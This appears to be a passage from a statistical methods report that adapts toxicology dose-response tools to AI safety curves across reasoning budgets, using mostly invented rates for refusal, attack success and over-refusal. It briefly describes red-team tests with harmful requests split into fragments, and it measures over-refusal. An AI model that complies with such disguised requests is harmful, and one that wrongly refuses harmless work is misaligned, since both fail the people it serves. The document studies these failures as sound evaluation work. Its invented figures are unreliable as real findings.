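With five budgets, one of the lines may be fitted to only two points, so it only compares two budgets. In that case, a researcher should run the whole procedure, including the choice of breakpoint, on simulated curves that rise and level off, and count how often it finds a false turn. Averaging over a range can also hide a turn. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on logic puzzles rose, fell and recovered as its budget grew, and a line fitted through the fall and the recovery could be flat.

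### The best curve without a turn

A third approach is to find the rising curve and the falling curve that best fit the data, then test whether even the better of the two misses the data by more than chance would explain. This requires neither a formula nor a breakpoint. *Testing nonparametric shape restrictions* (2019) covers tests of this general kind.

For the invented rates, the best rising curve starts at the measured 55%, then stays at about 68%. The best falling curve stays at about 69% through the first four budgets and drops to 52% at the fifth. Each curve's misfit is the sum of its squared distances from the data on the log-odds scale, each divided by the squared standard error. The misfit is 20.0 for the rising curve and 16.1 for the falling one. If the true curve were flat, which is the hardest monotonic case to rule out, a misfit of 16.1 or more would occur about once in 1,000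 experiments, so the data are very unlikely to come from a monotonic curve.

The result doesn't show where the curve turns, or how often. Unusual results at a single budget can also produce it, for instance if the provider updated the model while the researcher was collecting answers at that budget. The calculation above also treats the budgets as independent. If the same items appear at every budget, the researcher should use the full set of variances and covariances, or redraw whole items at random to estimate the misfit that chance would produce.

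### Six checks from toxicology

More and colleagues describe six checkpoints that Beausoleil and colleagues drew up for a 2016 report to the European Food Safety Authority. Each is a yes-or-no question about an apparent change in direction, and the data pass if the answer is no. The right-hand column below adapts the checkpoints to reasoning budgets and is not the toxicologists' work.

| Checkpoint | Possible equivalent for a safety curve |
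| --- | --- |
| Could random variation around a flat line explain the turn? | Test whether the safe rate depends on the budget at all |
| Could random variation around a monotonic curve explain it? | Compare the best monotonic curve with the measured rates |
| Could one outlying dose group explain it? | Leave out each budget in turn and repeat the test |
| Is the effect in one direction smaller than 5%? | Decide beforehand how large a rise and fall would matter |
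| Is the curve too steep to be biologically plausible? | Look for truncation or a changed prompt wherever the rate jumps |
| Does the curve have more or fewer than two directions? | Look for extra turns, which may be noise |

Beausoleil and colleagues used significance tests for the first two checkpoints and inspected plots for the rest, so the results depend partly on judgement. They searched for studies that had at least five dose groups and reported signs of non-monotonic responses, and could analyse 179 sets of animal data. Only 10 passed all six checkpoints, and another 36 passed five. In most of the data sets, a single outlying dose group probably caused the apparent turn.

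The 10 in 179 is better treated as evidence of how often an apparent turn holds up under close inspection. It does not estimate how often chemicals have non-monotonic effects, because the search picked out papers that discussed such effects, including one that looked for a turn and found none.

A turn that fails the outlier check may still be real. In a mouse study, caffeine increased movement at every dose except the highest, so the evidence for a reversal came from one dose group. Even so, More and colleagues accept the turn because other research explains why high doses of caffeine suppress movement. They note that the doses were poorly spaced for detecting it. Additional doses near the top of the range could have shown whether the decline was gradual.

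The invented safety curve fails the outlier check, in which the researcher leaves out each budget in turn. Without the peak of 79%, some evidence of a turn remains, because the best monotonic curve has a misfit of 7.1, which chance would produce about 3% of the time. But without the 52% at 16,000 tokens, the best rising curve has a misfit of only 2.3, which chance would produce about 30% of the time. The evidence for a fall depends heavily on this largest budget, so testing more budgets near 16,000 tokens would show whether the fall is real. A curve with only three budgets, like that of the simulated city agents whose collisions were lowest at middle effort, can never pass this check because the two points that remain always form a monotonic curve.

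### Resampling whole curves

Chevillotte and colleagues analysed the same toxicology data using a different method, which More and colleagues also describe. For each experiment, they generated 10,000 dose-response curves statistically equivalent to the measured one. They classified each curve by which doses differed significantly from each other, then reported the share of curves with each shape. These shares are easier to interpret than a yes-or-no result because they show which other shapes are compatible with the data.

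The shares can depend heavily on how the computer draws the samples. More and colleagues applied the method to further data sets using both ordinary random (Monte Carlo) sampling and Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the draws evenly over the possible values.

| Data and suspected shape | Share with that shape, Monte Carlo | Share with that shape, Latin hypercube |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heart rate 2 hours after a mixture of atropine and scopolamine (U) | 66.1% | 99.98% |
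| Body weight of newborn rats exposed to bisphenol A (inverted U) | 58.8% | 45.9% |
| Sperm count of rats exposed to bisphenol A (U) | 48.2% | 0% |

It is well understood that these drugs slow the heart at low doses and speed it up at higher ones, but a third of the Monte Carlo curves for heart rate only rose. For sperm count, the two methods give opposite results on whether a U-shaped curve is possible. More and colleagues conclude that there is "no gold standard" for these tests and that different methods may lead to different conclusions.

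A share of 66% also does not mean that the true curve has a 66% chance of turning, because the resampling starts from the measured averages, including any chance errors in them. Safety researchers who use this method should redraw whole items, so that repeated answers to one request stay together, and should state their rule for classifying each curve.

### A step placed after seeing the data

Researchers have often reported non-monotonic effects from bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. Montévil and colleagues (2020) reported such an effect on the mammary glands of young rats, using data from CLARITY-BPA, a large US research programme. They fitted a linear function with a step between doses of 25 and 250 micrograms per kilogram of body weight.

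More and colleagues reanalysed the results and concluded from the description of the method that the researchers had chosen the step's position based on the data, which invalidates an ordinary significance test. With six dose groups, for example, a step can go in five places. If each had a 5% chance of looking significant when the chemical did nothing, picking the most significant one could raise the chance of a false positive to as much as 25%.

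The reanalysis began with a test for any difference between the doses. Only the variation in the width of the gland's structures differed significantly (p = 0.03), though the gland's thickness came close (p = 0.06). A straight line did not fit significantly (p = 0.76), and neither did a quadratic (p = 0.23) or the more flexible curves that toxicologists normally use. A spline became significant only when it had enough joints to follow the noise. The difference came from the 25-microgram group alone. More and colleagues judged it reasonable to conclude that there was no dose response.

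Smooth curves can miss a sharp effect at one dose, so these results do not rule one out. More and colleagues accept that a replication or a clear biological explanation could change their conclusion. The problem with the step function was that it was chosen after the data had been seen. A researcher who sees the safe rate drop after 4,000 tokens can test for a step there, but only with new data. Simonsohn's breakpoint also depends on the data, but a fixed rule chooses it, so simulations can measure how often the whole procedure goes wrong.

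### Whether a turn needs an explanation

Toxicologists disagree about how much explanation they should demand before accepting that a curve changes direction. *Non-monotonic dose-response relationships and endocrine disruptors* (Lagarde, Beausoleil and colleagues, 2015) proposed a decision tree for substances that interfere with hormones. Assessors use it to consider the quality of the study, the number of doses, the available data, the statistical evidence and the biological plausibility. Studies with three or fewer dose groups, including the control, count as inconclusive. If the published data are too sparse for a proper test, the assessor awards points instead.

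This method rated 82 of 148 reported turns as moderately to highly plausible, a much larger share than passed the six checkpoints. The scoring may be too generous. Four doses that differ significantly from the control earn 16 points, enough for a "moderate" rating, but a response that rises and then levels off could earn those points too. Differences from the control show that the substance has an effect, but showing a turn also requires a difference between the peak and the doses beyond it.

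Zoeller and Vandenberg (2015), in *Assessing dose–response relationships for endocrine disrupting chemicals (EDCs)*, welcomed the proposal but objected to its last step, which requires a known mechanism for curves that change direction. They argued that this is a double standard, because regulators accept monotonic curves without one. Finding a mechanism can also take decades. Scientists still debate how polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs) damage the nervous system, although nobody seriously doubts that they do. Zoeller and Vandenberg accepted strict statistics and agreed that the three doses of a typical guideline study are too few to judge a curve's shape.

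Their argument applies well to reasoning models. If safety clearly falls beyond 8,000 tokens in two independent experiments, a developer should act on it even if nobody can explain it. An explanation matters more when someone wants to apply the result to another model or kind of request. Lagarde and colleagues did allow for unexplained turns, which they classed as "suspected" and in need of further study.

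A post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, *Noted psychology researchers and methods skeptics Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn write* (2014), questions whether the turn deserves so much attention. A U-shaped curve usually comes from two opposing effects, and the post argues that those effects matter more than whether their sum changes direction. In the simulated city, for example, a developer who knows that higher effort improves an agent's moves but slows its decisions can work on the delay, whether or not the collision curve has a minimum. The turn matters more to someone who must choose a single budget and cannot change the model.

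### A worked test on mathematics accuracy

*Does Thinking More always Help?* gives enough information to test one reported turn, in which its smallest model's accuracy on 1,320 school mathematics problems rose from 82.2% to 87.3% and then fell to 70.3%. A simple test treats the three accuracies as if they came from separate sets of problems:

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n).

| Change | Difference | Standard error | z |
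| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 385 to 1,100 tokens | +5.1 points | 1.40 points | 3.7 |
| 1,100 to 15,980 tokens | −17.0 points | 1.56 points | −10.9 |

The model answered the same problems each time, so a paired test would be better. McNemar's test counts the problems that change from wrong to right (b) and from right to wrong (c), and calculates z = (b − c)/√(b + c). The published averages do not determine b and c, but they do limit them. Between 385 and 1,100 tokens, the model gained 67 correct answers overall. It had 235 wrong answers at 385 tokens, so b is at most 235 and c is at most 168. Those values give a z of 3.3, and smaller ones would give a higher z. By the same reasoning, the fall is at least 9.5 standard errors.

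Both changes are therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, assuming one answer per problem at each length. The peak at 1,100 tokens was presumably the highest of several points, which exaggerates the rise somewhat. Even if it was the highest of ten, multiplying the p-value by ten to correct for this leaves it well below 1%.

The next check is whether every point on the curve uses the same kind of dose. In the published plots, a cap on reasoning produced the points below the model's natural length, and inserting "Wait" produced the points above it. If the rise came from loosening the cap and the fall from adding "Wait", the curve would combine two different experiments, and it could change direction even if neither experiment did so by itself.

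This problem doesn't affect the three accuracies tested above, because 385 tokens is the natural length and both longer averages come from inserting "Wait". They show that a few insertions raised this model's accuracy on these problems and many insertions lowered it. They don't show that 15,980 tokens of reasoning would lower accuracy if the model produced that much without the insertions. The points below the natural length need a separate analysis.

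The researchers also used "Wait" to reach an exact or minimum number of tokens, from 256 to 16,384. They describe the results as the same non-monotonic trend, but in the plot captions they mention only a decline in accuracy as the budget grows. A decline alone would be evidence that very long reasoning hurts accuracy, but not that accuracy rises to a peak first.

### Turns on single questions

Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, looked for changes in direction on individual questions. They gave four open-weight models 2,017 mathematics and science questions under seven output limits, from 64 to 4,096 tokens. Each model answered each question once at each limit. They called a question non-monotone for a model if a correct answer at one limit became a wrong answer at a higher one.

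Some of these changes came from truncation, so they repeated the count using only completed answers.

| Model and test | Non-monotone questions, all answers | Non-monotone questions, completed answers only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3 8B, graduate-level science | 25.8% | 19.1% |
| Qwen-3 32B, school mathematics | 11.7% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.3 70B, competition mathematics | 10.6% | 10.3% |

Truncation explains most of Qwen's apparent turns but hardly any of the larger Llama model's. Guedes de Souza and Panisson conclude that the remaining cases are genuine overthinking, in which extra tokens derailed correct reasoning.

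The experiment does not support that conclusion well. The prompts never mentioned the token limit, so a model received the same input whether the limit was 1,024 or 4,096. The researchers also set the temperature to zero, which is meant to make a model give the same output each time. A model that finishes its answer within 1,024 tokens should therefore write the same answer under a limit of 4,096. If a completed answer changes from right to wrong, the most likely cause is variation between runs, such as small numerical differences between servers.

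Other results fit this explanation. Llama-3 8B had by far the most changes between completed answers, and it was the only model that ran on three providers. Yet its accuracy on school mathematics fell only from 68.7% at 1,024 tokens to 67.0% at 4,096, so gains must have offset most of the losses.

Guedes de Souza and Panisson also found that only 6% to 14% of the non-monotone questions were non-monotone for more than one model. They take this as a sign that overthinking is specific to each model. But if four models were each non-monotone on 5% to 10% of questions, independently and at random, the overlap would be about 8% to 15%. Repeating every question several times at the same limit would show how many answers change by chance.

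This matters even more for safety tests, which often sample answers at a higher temperature. Suppose a model handles a request safely 90% of the time at every budget, and a tester records one answer at each of seven budgets. On average, 46% of such requests would have a safe answer at a lower budget than an unsafe one, and would therefore count as non-monotone even though the budget had no effect.

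### Many models and many tasks

A study that tests many curves will find some turns by chance, but how many depends on the true shapes. In the two-lines test at the 5% level, with a breakpoint chosen in advance, a flat curve produces a false turn only if both lines are wrongly significant in opposite directions, which happens about 0.5% of the time. If the curve rises steeply and then levels off, the first line is correctly significant, so a false turn requires only that the second line wrongly show a significant fall, which happens about 5% of the time. Across the 135 combinations of model and question set that Gema and colleagues tested, one would expect fewer than one false turn if every true curve were flat, but about seven if every curve rose steeply and then levelled off.

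The simplest correction divides the significance level by the number of curves. For 135 curves, each slope would need a one-sided p-value below 0.00037. The rise in mathematics accuracy, with a p-value of about 0.00013, would pass. In the invented safety example, the weaker of the two lines has a p-value of 0.002, which is low enough for a study of about 25 curves but not for one of 135.

This correction can miss real turns when there are many curves. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It ranks the p-values of m curves from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is no more than 0.05 × k/m, and accepts the first k curves as having turns. Under suitable conditions, this keeps the expected share of false turns among those reported at or below 5%. Each curve's p-value is the larger of the two from its slope tests, since both tests have to succeed.

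The count of curves should include any that the researcher tried but did not report. *Does Thinking More always Help?* used three models, three sets of problems and three ways of lengthening the reasoning, which makes 27 possible curves. These are not independent confirmations, because they share models and problems. One set has only 30 problems, so an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of 9 percentage points, and a 5-point rise would be weak evidence of a real change.

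Independent data are a better safeguard than any correction. A researcher can search for turns in half of the items, fix the direction and breakpoint of the most promising ones, and then test only those on the other half. Research on bisphenol A shows why this is worthwhile. One study suggested that sperm quality was best at intermediate doses, and another suggested that sperm count was lowest there, but the larger CLARITY-BPA study found no sign of either pattern.

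## Estimating thresholds and acceptable ranges

Once a researcher has fitted a curve and tested its shape, a developer usually wants a number to act on, such as the smallest budget that makes a model safe enough. People use "threshold" for several such numbers, and at least four of them appear in the worked example where a model recognises a disguised harmful request but may later reason its way into helping.

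| Meaning of "threshold" | Value in the worked example |
| --- | --- |
| Lowest dose with any effect | None, because refusals rise from the first token |
| Dose that reaches a required safety level | 910 tokens, for refusing 80% of requests |
| Turning point | 1,860 tokens |
| Dose at which a harm exceeds a limit | 2,110 tokens, for a 10% chance of going astray |

A developer told only that "the threshold is about 2,000 tokens" would not know whether to stay above or below it. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* makes similar distinctions for human data, where the target can be a chosen adverse change, an exposure below which there is no appreciable harm, or the lowest point of a U-shaped risk curve.

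### When a study finds no effect

Toxicologists have traditionally looked for the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), the highest tested dose at which a study finds no significant harm. Suppose a tester gives a model 100 different harmless requests at each reasoning budget and counts wrongful refusals.

| Budget (invented) | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
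| Over-refusal rate | 5% | 7% | 12% | 20% |

Only the rate at 8,000 tokens is significantly higher than the rate at 1,000 at the 5% level. The NOAEL is therefore 4,000 tokens, even though the measured rate there is more than double the rate at 1,000 (p = 0.08). With 1,000 requests per budget and the same rates, the increase at 4,000 tokens becomes significant and the NOAEL drops to 2,000. The smaller study gives a more lenient limit only because it has less statistical power.

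A NOAEL does not correspond to any fixed level of risk. More, Bampidis and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment*, calculated how much harm could have gone undetected at the NOAELs of 11 substances. For the fungicide famoxadone, up to 29% of otherwise unaffected animals could have developed cataracts. For a thyroid change caused by the insecticide spinosad, the figure was 2.7%.

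### The benchmark dose

The benchmark dose avoids this problem because the researcher chooses the size of the effect first, then uses the whole fitted curve to estimate the dose that produces it. For yes-or-no outcomes, More and colleagues measure the effect as extra risk:

extra risk = (p(d) − p₀) / (1 − p₀),

where p(d) is the rate of harm at dose d and p₀ is the background rate. Their usual choice is an extra risk of 10%. Regulators normally base safety limits on the lower end of the benchmark dose's 90% interval, which they call the BMDL. Below that dose, the effect is unlikely to be larger than the chosen one.

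A logistic curve in the logarithm of the budget fits the over-refusal data above well. It gives a rate of 4.5% at 1,000 tokens, which serves as the background, so an extra risk of 10% means a rate of 14.1%. The curve reaches that rate at about 4,800 tokens, with a 90% interval from 3,300 to 7,100.

With 1,000 requests per budget and the same rates, the interval narrows to 4,300–5,400 tokens. Its lower limit rises from 3,300 to 4,300, whereas the NOAEL fell from 4,000 to 2,000. Collecting more data therefore benefits a researcher who uses the benchmark dose, but one who uses the NOAEL can get a more lenient limit by collecting less.

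The 10% figure is a convention from animal studies, most of which cannot detect a smaller increase. It would be far too lenient for many safety measures. If a model complies with 1% of harmful requests, an extra risk of 10% would raise that rate to 10.9%. Before seeing the data, a safety researcher should choose the change according to how much harm it would do.

The analyst also has to choose a background rate. The example uses the rate at 1,000 tokens rather than at zero, because switching reasoning off may change more than the dose. For nutrients, More and colleagues similarly suggest taking the background from a chosen intake above zero, because zero intake is itself harmful.

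They recommend averaging over several curves and treating the result with suspicion if the upper end of the interval is more than 50 times the lower end, or if the benchmark dose is less than a tenth of the lowest dose tested. They acknowledge that these cut-offs have no theoretical basis.

More and colleagues' standard curves are all monotonic, so their method needs changes before it can describe a safety curve that changes direction. Sometimes the change in direction is an artefact. In a study of the plant toxin lasiocarpine, all the female rats on the highest dose had died by week 69. This group had fewer tumours than the groups on lower doses, presumably because the rats did not live long enough to develop them. Truncated answers can make a model look safer at large reasoning budgets in much the same way. More and colleagues allow researchers to exclude a high dose when a different effect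 has clearly distorted the result, provided they document the reason.

If the turn is real, the researcher can fit a curve that allows a turning point and state the direction of the change. For example, the benchmark dose could be the budget above the turning point at which attack success has risen 5 points from its minimum.

### Locating a turning point

Bootstrapping can give an interval for the turning point as well as testing whether there is one. The procedure is:

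1. Draw items at random with replacement until the new sample has as many items as the original. Keep all the answers to an item together, at every budget.
2. Refit the curve, repeating any choice between formulas.
3. Record the turning point and the height of the curve there. If the curve doesn't turn within the range, record that.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the turning points.

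Samples whose fitted curve has no turning point have to stay in the results. If 10% of the fitted curves are still rising at the largest budget, the upper end of the interval is "above 16,000 tokens", and dropping those samples would make the estimate of the turning point look more precise than it is.

A flat peak makes the location hard to estimate, even when the height is easy. Let x be the number of doublings of the budget and x* the location of the peak. For a quadratic, the standard error of the location is approximately

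SE(x*) ≈ SE(slope at the peak) / |curvature|,

where the curvature is the change in slope per doubling. The flatter the peak, the smaller the curvature and the larger the error. The standard error of the height doesn't depend on the curvature at all.

The table applies this to five budgets, doubling from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens. The rate peaks at 4,000 tokens, and each rate has a standard error of 2 points.

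| Fall in the safe rate one doubling from the peak (invented) | 95% interval for the height | 95% interval for the location |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 points | ±2.7 points | 3,700 to 4,400 tokens |
| 1.5 points | ±2.7 points | 3,000 to 5,300 tokens |
| 0.5 points | ±2.7 points | None, because the data cannot show that there is a peak |

In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) report that a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 was 54.8% accurate on 198 difficult science questions at 8,000 tokens, 55.6% at 10,000 and 54.9% at 12,000. They place the peak at about 10,000 tokens, but the difference from 8,000 or 12,000 is equivalent to fewer than two questions. The best accuracy is close to 55% wherever in this range the peak lies.

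For a flat peak, it's more useful to report the range of budgets that do almost as well as the best one. In the worked example, every budget from 1,320 to 2,720 tokens is within 2 points of the maximum. A developer could choose the smallest of these without losing much safety.

### Thresholds that depend on difficulty

Zhou and colleagues also examined how the turning point changes with difficulty. They used budget forcing to test two models at 32 budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. On 500 mathematics problems sorted into five levels, accuracy on the easiest two levels peaked at roughly 1,500 tokens, and changes from right to wrong began to outnumber changes from wrong to right at about 2,000. On the hardest, both happened at about 8,000 tokens.

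The direction of this difference is plausible, but some of the study's other numbers don't fit its design. On 60 competition problems, Zhou and colleagues report that accuracy fell by 0.9 points between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens, with a 95% interval of 0.4 to 1.4. They describe one answer per problem at each budget, so the smallest possible change would be 1.7 points. They also count 24 changes to a right answer and 79 to a wrong one from 12,000 tokens onwards. That would be a net loss of 55 correct answers out of 60, far more than a fall of 0.9 points. Either the study used more answers than it describes or the counts are wrong. The bootstrap intervals cover these changes and the accuracy differences but not the locations of the peaks, so 2,000 and 8,000 tokens are rough estimates.

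"Difficulty" may also be too vague a guide to the right budget. Lee, Rush and Vafa (2025), in *Critical Thinking*, separated the number of steps a task needs from the number of situations the model has to distinguish. For example, finding whether a string of digits contains an even number of 1s takes one step per digit, but the model only has to distinguish two situations, even and odd. Across 11 models, the reasoning length with the highest accuracy rose with the number of steps (average correlation 0.80). Its correlation with the number of situations was inconsistent, averaging 0.23 and ranging from −0.88 to 0.84 across individual models.

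Lee and colleagues then predicted the best length for new problems and kept only answers close to that length, which raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 94.3% to 97.0%. They did not set the models' reasoning lengths, so assigning a budget might not have the same effect.

Neither study measured safety, but a harmful request split into fragments also takes more steps to understand than one stated openly. If the best budget depends on the number of steps, a threshold estimated from a mix of requests would apply only to that mix. Researchers could estimate separate thresholds for requests with different numbers of fragments. They should not group requests by how often the model handled them safely in the same data, because chance would then affect both the groups and the curves.

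### From a required level back to a dose

A researcher can find the dose that reaches a required level by solving the fitted curve for d. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) applies this idea to a language model, although the dose is the number of rules rather than reasoning tokens. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, copied meaningless text while replacing certain words according to a list of 1 to 256 rules. The experiment covered 2,958 requests and 642,430 replacements, each scored as right or wrong.

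Kutomanov first defines capacity as the number of rules at which the share of correct replacements falls to a chosen level, and compares this to a drug's effective dose. In this calculation, harder requests pull the average down, so for 95% of all replacements to be correct, a request of median difficulty needs a success rate of 99.3% (log-odds of 4.97). A safety researcher who requires 95% safe answers must also distinguish the rate for a typical item from the average over all items.

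The reported capacity is 36.6 ± 5.4 rules at the 95% level, and about half that when every word needs replacing. Kutomanov calculates it by adding up the losses in log-odds from every rule on the list until they use up the available margin. Any single replacement involves only one rule, so this capacity is not an effective dose in the usual sense. Under the fitted formulas, a median request with 37 rules and few replacements would still have log-odds of about 16, making success almost certain. The failure rate for replacements would reach 5% only far beyond the 128 rules that the fit covers.

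GPT-4o mini's accuracy only fell as the number of rules grew, so each accuracy level corresponded to one number of rules. Kutomanov notes that other models' curves might have peaks or troughs. A curve that rises and then falls can cross the same level twice. In the worked example, the refusal rate reaches 80% at 910 tokens and drops below 80% again at 4,460. Software that returns only one token count could report either number. A developer who treated 910 as a minimum and set no maximum might choose 16,000 tokens, where the model refuses only 45% of requests.

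### Acceptable ranges

Nutrition scientists face the same problem with vitamins and minerals. In their opinion on non-monotonic responses, More and colleagues describe an acceptable range of oral intake, below which the risk of deficiency rises and above which the risk of toxicity rises.

The usual method for food additives, which divides a reference dose by a safety factor, does not suit nutrients. The European Food Safety Authority's *Statement on the derivation of Health‐Based Guidance Values (HBGVs) for regulated products* cites a 2002 report for the World Health Organization that reached this conclusion about essential trace elements. Suppose people need 2 mg of a mineral a day and it becomes toxic at 20 mg. Dividing 20 mg by a safety factor of 100 would set the limit at 0.2 mg, and people who kept to it would become deficient. Even without a safety factor, the lower limit of a benchmark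 dose can fall below what the body needs if the data are uncertain enough.

Researchers can instead model both harms together. *Critical Review of Exposure and Effects*, a review of copper in the diet, describes an analysis that combined 208 data points on deficiency with 207 on excess. The analysts ranked health effects by severity to compare different kinds of harm, and obtained a U-shaped curve.

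For a reasoning budget, the worked example gives an acceptable range of 910 to 4,460 tokens if the model must refuse at least 80% of harmful requests. Suppose the fitted refusal rate has a standard error of 2 points at every budget. The bounds then have these intervals:

| Bound (invented example) | Estimate | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower | 910 tokens | 800 to 1,050 |
| Upper | 4,460 tokens | 3,640 to 5,300 |

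The upper bound is much less certain because the curve falls more slowly than it rises, so a small error in the rate shifts the crossing point a long way. A cautious developer would use the inner ends of the intervals and stay between 1,050 and 3,640 tokens.

A stricter requirement can leave no budget that is clearly acceptable. If the model had to refuse at least 86% of requests, the estimated range would be 1,230 to 2,960 tokens. But even at the peak, where the estimated refusal rate is 88.9%, the one-sided 95% lower limit is 85.6%, which is below the requirement. More data might show that some of these budgets meet it.

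### Two limits at once

A developer who also limits over-refusal can accept only the budgets that meet both limits:

{d : A(d) ≤ a and O(d) ≤ o},

where A is the attack success rate, O is the over-refusal rate, and a and o are their limits. Take the same refusal curve, with attack success limited to 20%, and the over-refusal curve from the benchmark dose example, based on 100 requests per budget. The last column keeps only budgets at which the one-sided 95% limit of each rate is acceptable.

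| Limit on over-refusal (invented) | Range from the estimates | Range allowing for uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 910 to 2,960 tokens | 1,050 to 1,760 tokens |
| 5% | 910 to 1,150 tokens | Empty |
| 4% | Empty | Empty |

At a limit of 4%, over-refusal becomes too high at about 850 tokens (slightly below the smallest budget tested), before attack success becomes low enough at 910. More data would probably help little unless it changed these estimates, so the developer would need a better model, an additional safeguard or a different limit. At 5%, more data could settle whether the narrow estimated range is real.

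Adding the two rates to get a single score would hide this problem, because some budget always has the best score even when none is acceptable. Separate limits also require the developer to decide how much of each harm to tolerate.

The acceptable range may well be empty for some real models. On Ri and colleagues' difficult prompts, GPT-OSS-20B had an attack success rate of 26.5% and an over-refusal rate of 44.9% at its natural reasoning length. Less reasoning tended to increase attack success, and more reasoning changed neither rate much. A developer who wanted both rates below 20% would probably find no suitable budget.

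### Methods that assume more is worse

Early cancer trials look for the maximum tolerated dose, the highest dose with an acceptable risk of serious side effects. *Learning the Maximum Tolerated Dose for Continuous Toxicity via Monotone Bayesian Trees* (Lee, 2026) presents two tree-based methods for estimating it. They do not assume a particular formula for the dose-toxicity curve, but they require that it never falls as the dose rises. In simulated trials of up to 45 patients, the two methods had the lowest average error on four of seven curves.

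That assumption is reasonable for drugs that kill cells, but it can fail badly for a reasoning budget. The worked example gives these attack success rates:

| Budget | 250 tokens | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack success rate | 61% | 38% | 18% | 11% | 18% | 33% |
| Closest curve that never falls | 29% | 29% | 29% | 29% | 29% | 33% |

With a limit of 20%, three of the six budgets are acceptable. One of Lee's methods fits an unrestricted curve and then replaces it with the closest curve that never falls. The bottom row shows the result when each budget has equal weight. Every value exceeds 20%, so a researcher using this method would conclude that no budget is safe enough.

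Another problem is that these trials start at a low dose and move up cautiously. This protects patients from a toxic drug, but here the lowest budget is the most dangerous. If a trial started at 500 tokens and found an attack success rate of 38%, the method would rate every larger budget as at least as bad, and the trial would stay at 500. Lee's main comparison also uses a rule that never lowers the dose, so a trial that passed the turning point could not go back. Users of the accompanying software can switch this rule off.

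Even a correct estimate of the highest acceptable dose, 4,460 tokens in the example, would leave out the lower bound of 910. A method like Lee's could still suit over-refusal if earlier evidence showed that over-refusal only rises with the budget. For attack success, the researcher needs a method that allows the curve to change direction and estimates both bounds.

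## Choosing budget levels and the limits of extrapolation

A study can establish an acceptable range of 910 to 4,460 tokens only if it tested budgets near both ends. The number and spacing of budgets determine which curve shapes the study can detect, and no formula can make up for an untested level.

### Two, three and five levels

Testing two budget levels measures only the difference between them. If a model refuses 70% of harmful requests at both 1,000 and 16,000 tokens, the rate may be constant between those budgets, or it may rise to 90% and fall back.

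Three budget levels can show a change in direction, but a quadratic has three parameters and can fit any three rates exactly, so no data remain to check whether it is the right formula. Four levels leave one data point for checking, and five leave two.

The toxicologists' minimums mentioned earlier are similar. Lagarde and colleagues call for a control and at least three doses, and the review that More and colleagues describe used a minimum of five dose groups.

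Another reason to prefer five levels is that with four, a curve with a single peak always fails the check in which the researcher leaves out each level in turn. If the peak is at the second level, leaving out the first leaves only a fall, and if it is at the third, leaving out the fourth leaves only a rise. With five levels the curve can pass, but only if the peak is at the middle one.

### Predicting a fourth effort level

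Fu and colleagues tested GPT-oss-120b on harmful requests split across a document and reported overall safe rates of 27.0% at low effort, 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high. Suppose these levels are equally spaced and a developer wants to predict the safe rate one level above high.

The safe rate has gained 37.6 points and then 15.8, a drop of 21.8 points between gains. In a quadratic, the next gain is another 21.8 points smaller, at −6.0 points, so the safe rate falls to 74.4%. In a geometrically saturating curve, each gain is a fixed fraction of the previous one, here 0.42, so the next gain is 6.6 points and the safe rate rises to 87.0%, on the way to a plateau at about 92%. Both curves fit the three rates exactly, and neither extrapolation is meant as a forecast.

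Other choices matter as much as the formula:

| Curve through the same three rates | Predicted safe rate at the next step |
| --- | --- |
| Quadratic, equal steps | 74.4% |
| Quadratic on the log-odds scale, equal steps | 80.8% |
| Saturating, equal steps | 87.0% |
| Quadratic in the logarithm of reasoning length | 97.2% |

The last row drops the assumption of equal steps. It uses the reasoning lengths that Fu and colleagues measured for the smaller GPT-oss-20b, which grew about sixfold from low to medium effort but only doubled from medium to high. If the next step is another doubling, the predicted decline disappears. The quadratic in the first row turns down largely because it treats a sixfold increase and a doubling as the same distance.

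That predicted decline also requires a low-effort rate below 33%. As noted earlier, the reported 27.0% is too low to be an equally weighted average over the three text lengths. If the rate at 16,000 tokens of text was above 15%, the equally weighted average would exceed 33%, and the first row would predict a rise.

Even with the right formula, extrapolation magnifies sampling error. For three rates y₁, y₂ and y₃, in order, the quadratic's prediction is y₁ − 3y₂ + 3y₃. If the rates have independent errors, each with a standard error of 2 points, the prediction has a standard error of √19 × 2, or 8.7 points. Its 95% interval is 74.4% ± 17 points, which includes the saturating curve's 87.0%.

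### Where to put the levels

Before the main experiment, a small pilot should record how many reasoning tokens the model actually uses at each setting and how many replies it fails to finish. Settings that produce the same token use count as one dose, even if they have different names. The pilot can also show whether most items are so easy or so hard that no budget could change the result.

For the main study, a constant ratio between levels usually makes more sense than a constant difference. Doubling from 500 to 16,000 tokens gives six levels, while six equally spaced levels would leave nothing between 500 and 3,600. Reasoning switched off should be a separate condition, for the reasons given earlier, and should not count towards the five levels needed to judge the curve. The highest level should be the largest budget that users will be able to choose, so that nobody has to extrapolate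 to it.

*How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method*, a guide to early drug trials, shows how a trial can miss its target dose if the doses tested are all too low or too high, or if the target falls in a gap between two of them. Several doses near the target work best. A safety researcher who finds an apparent peak at 4,000 tokens could add levels at about 2,800 and 5,700, then use new items to test whether the curve changes direction.

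Guedes de Souza and Panisson found that most changes from a right answer to a wrong one happened at limits of 1,024 tokens or more. Right answers were rarer at small limits, so there were fewer to lose, and random variation between runs would produce much the same pattern. The finding is therefore weak grounds for concentrating budget levels at 1,024 tokens and above.

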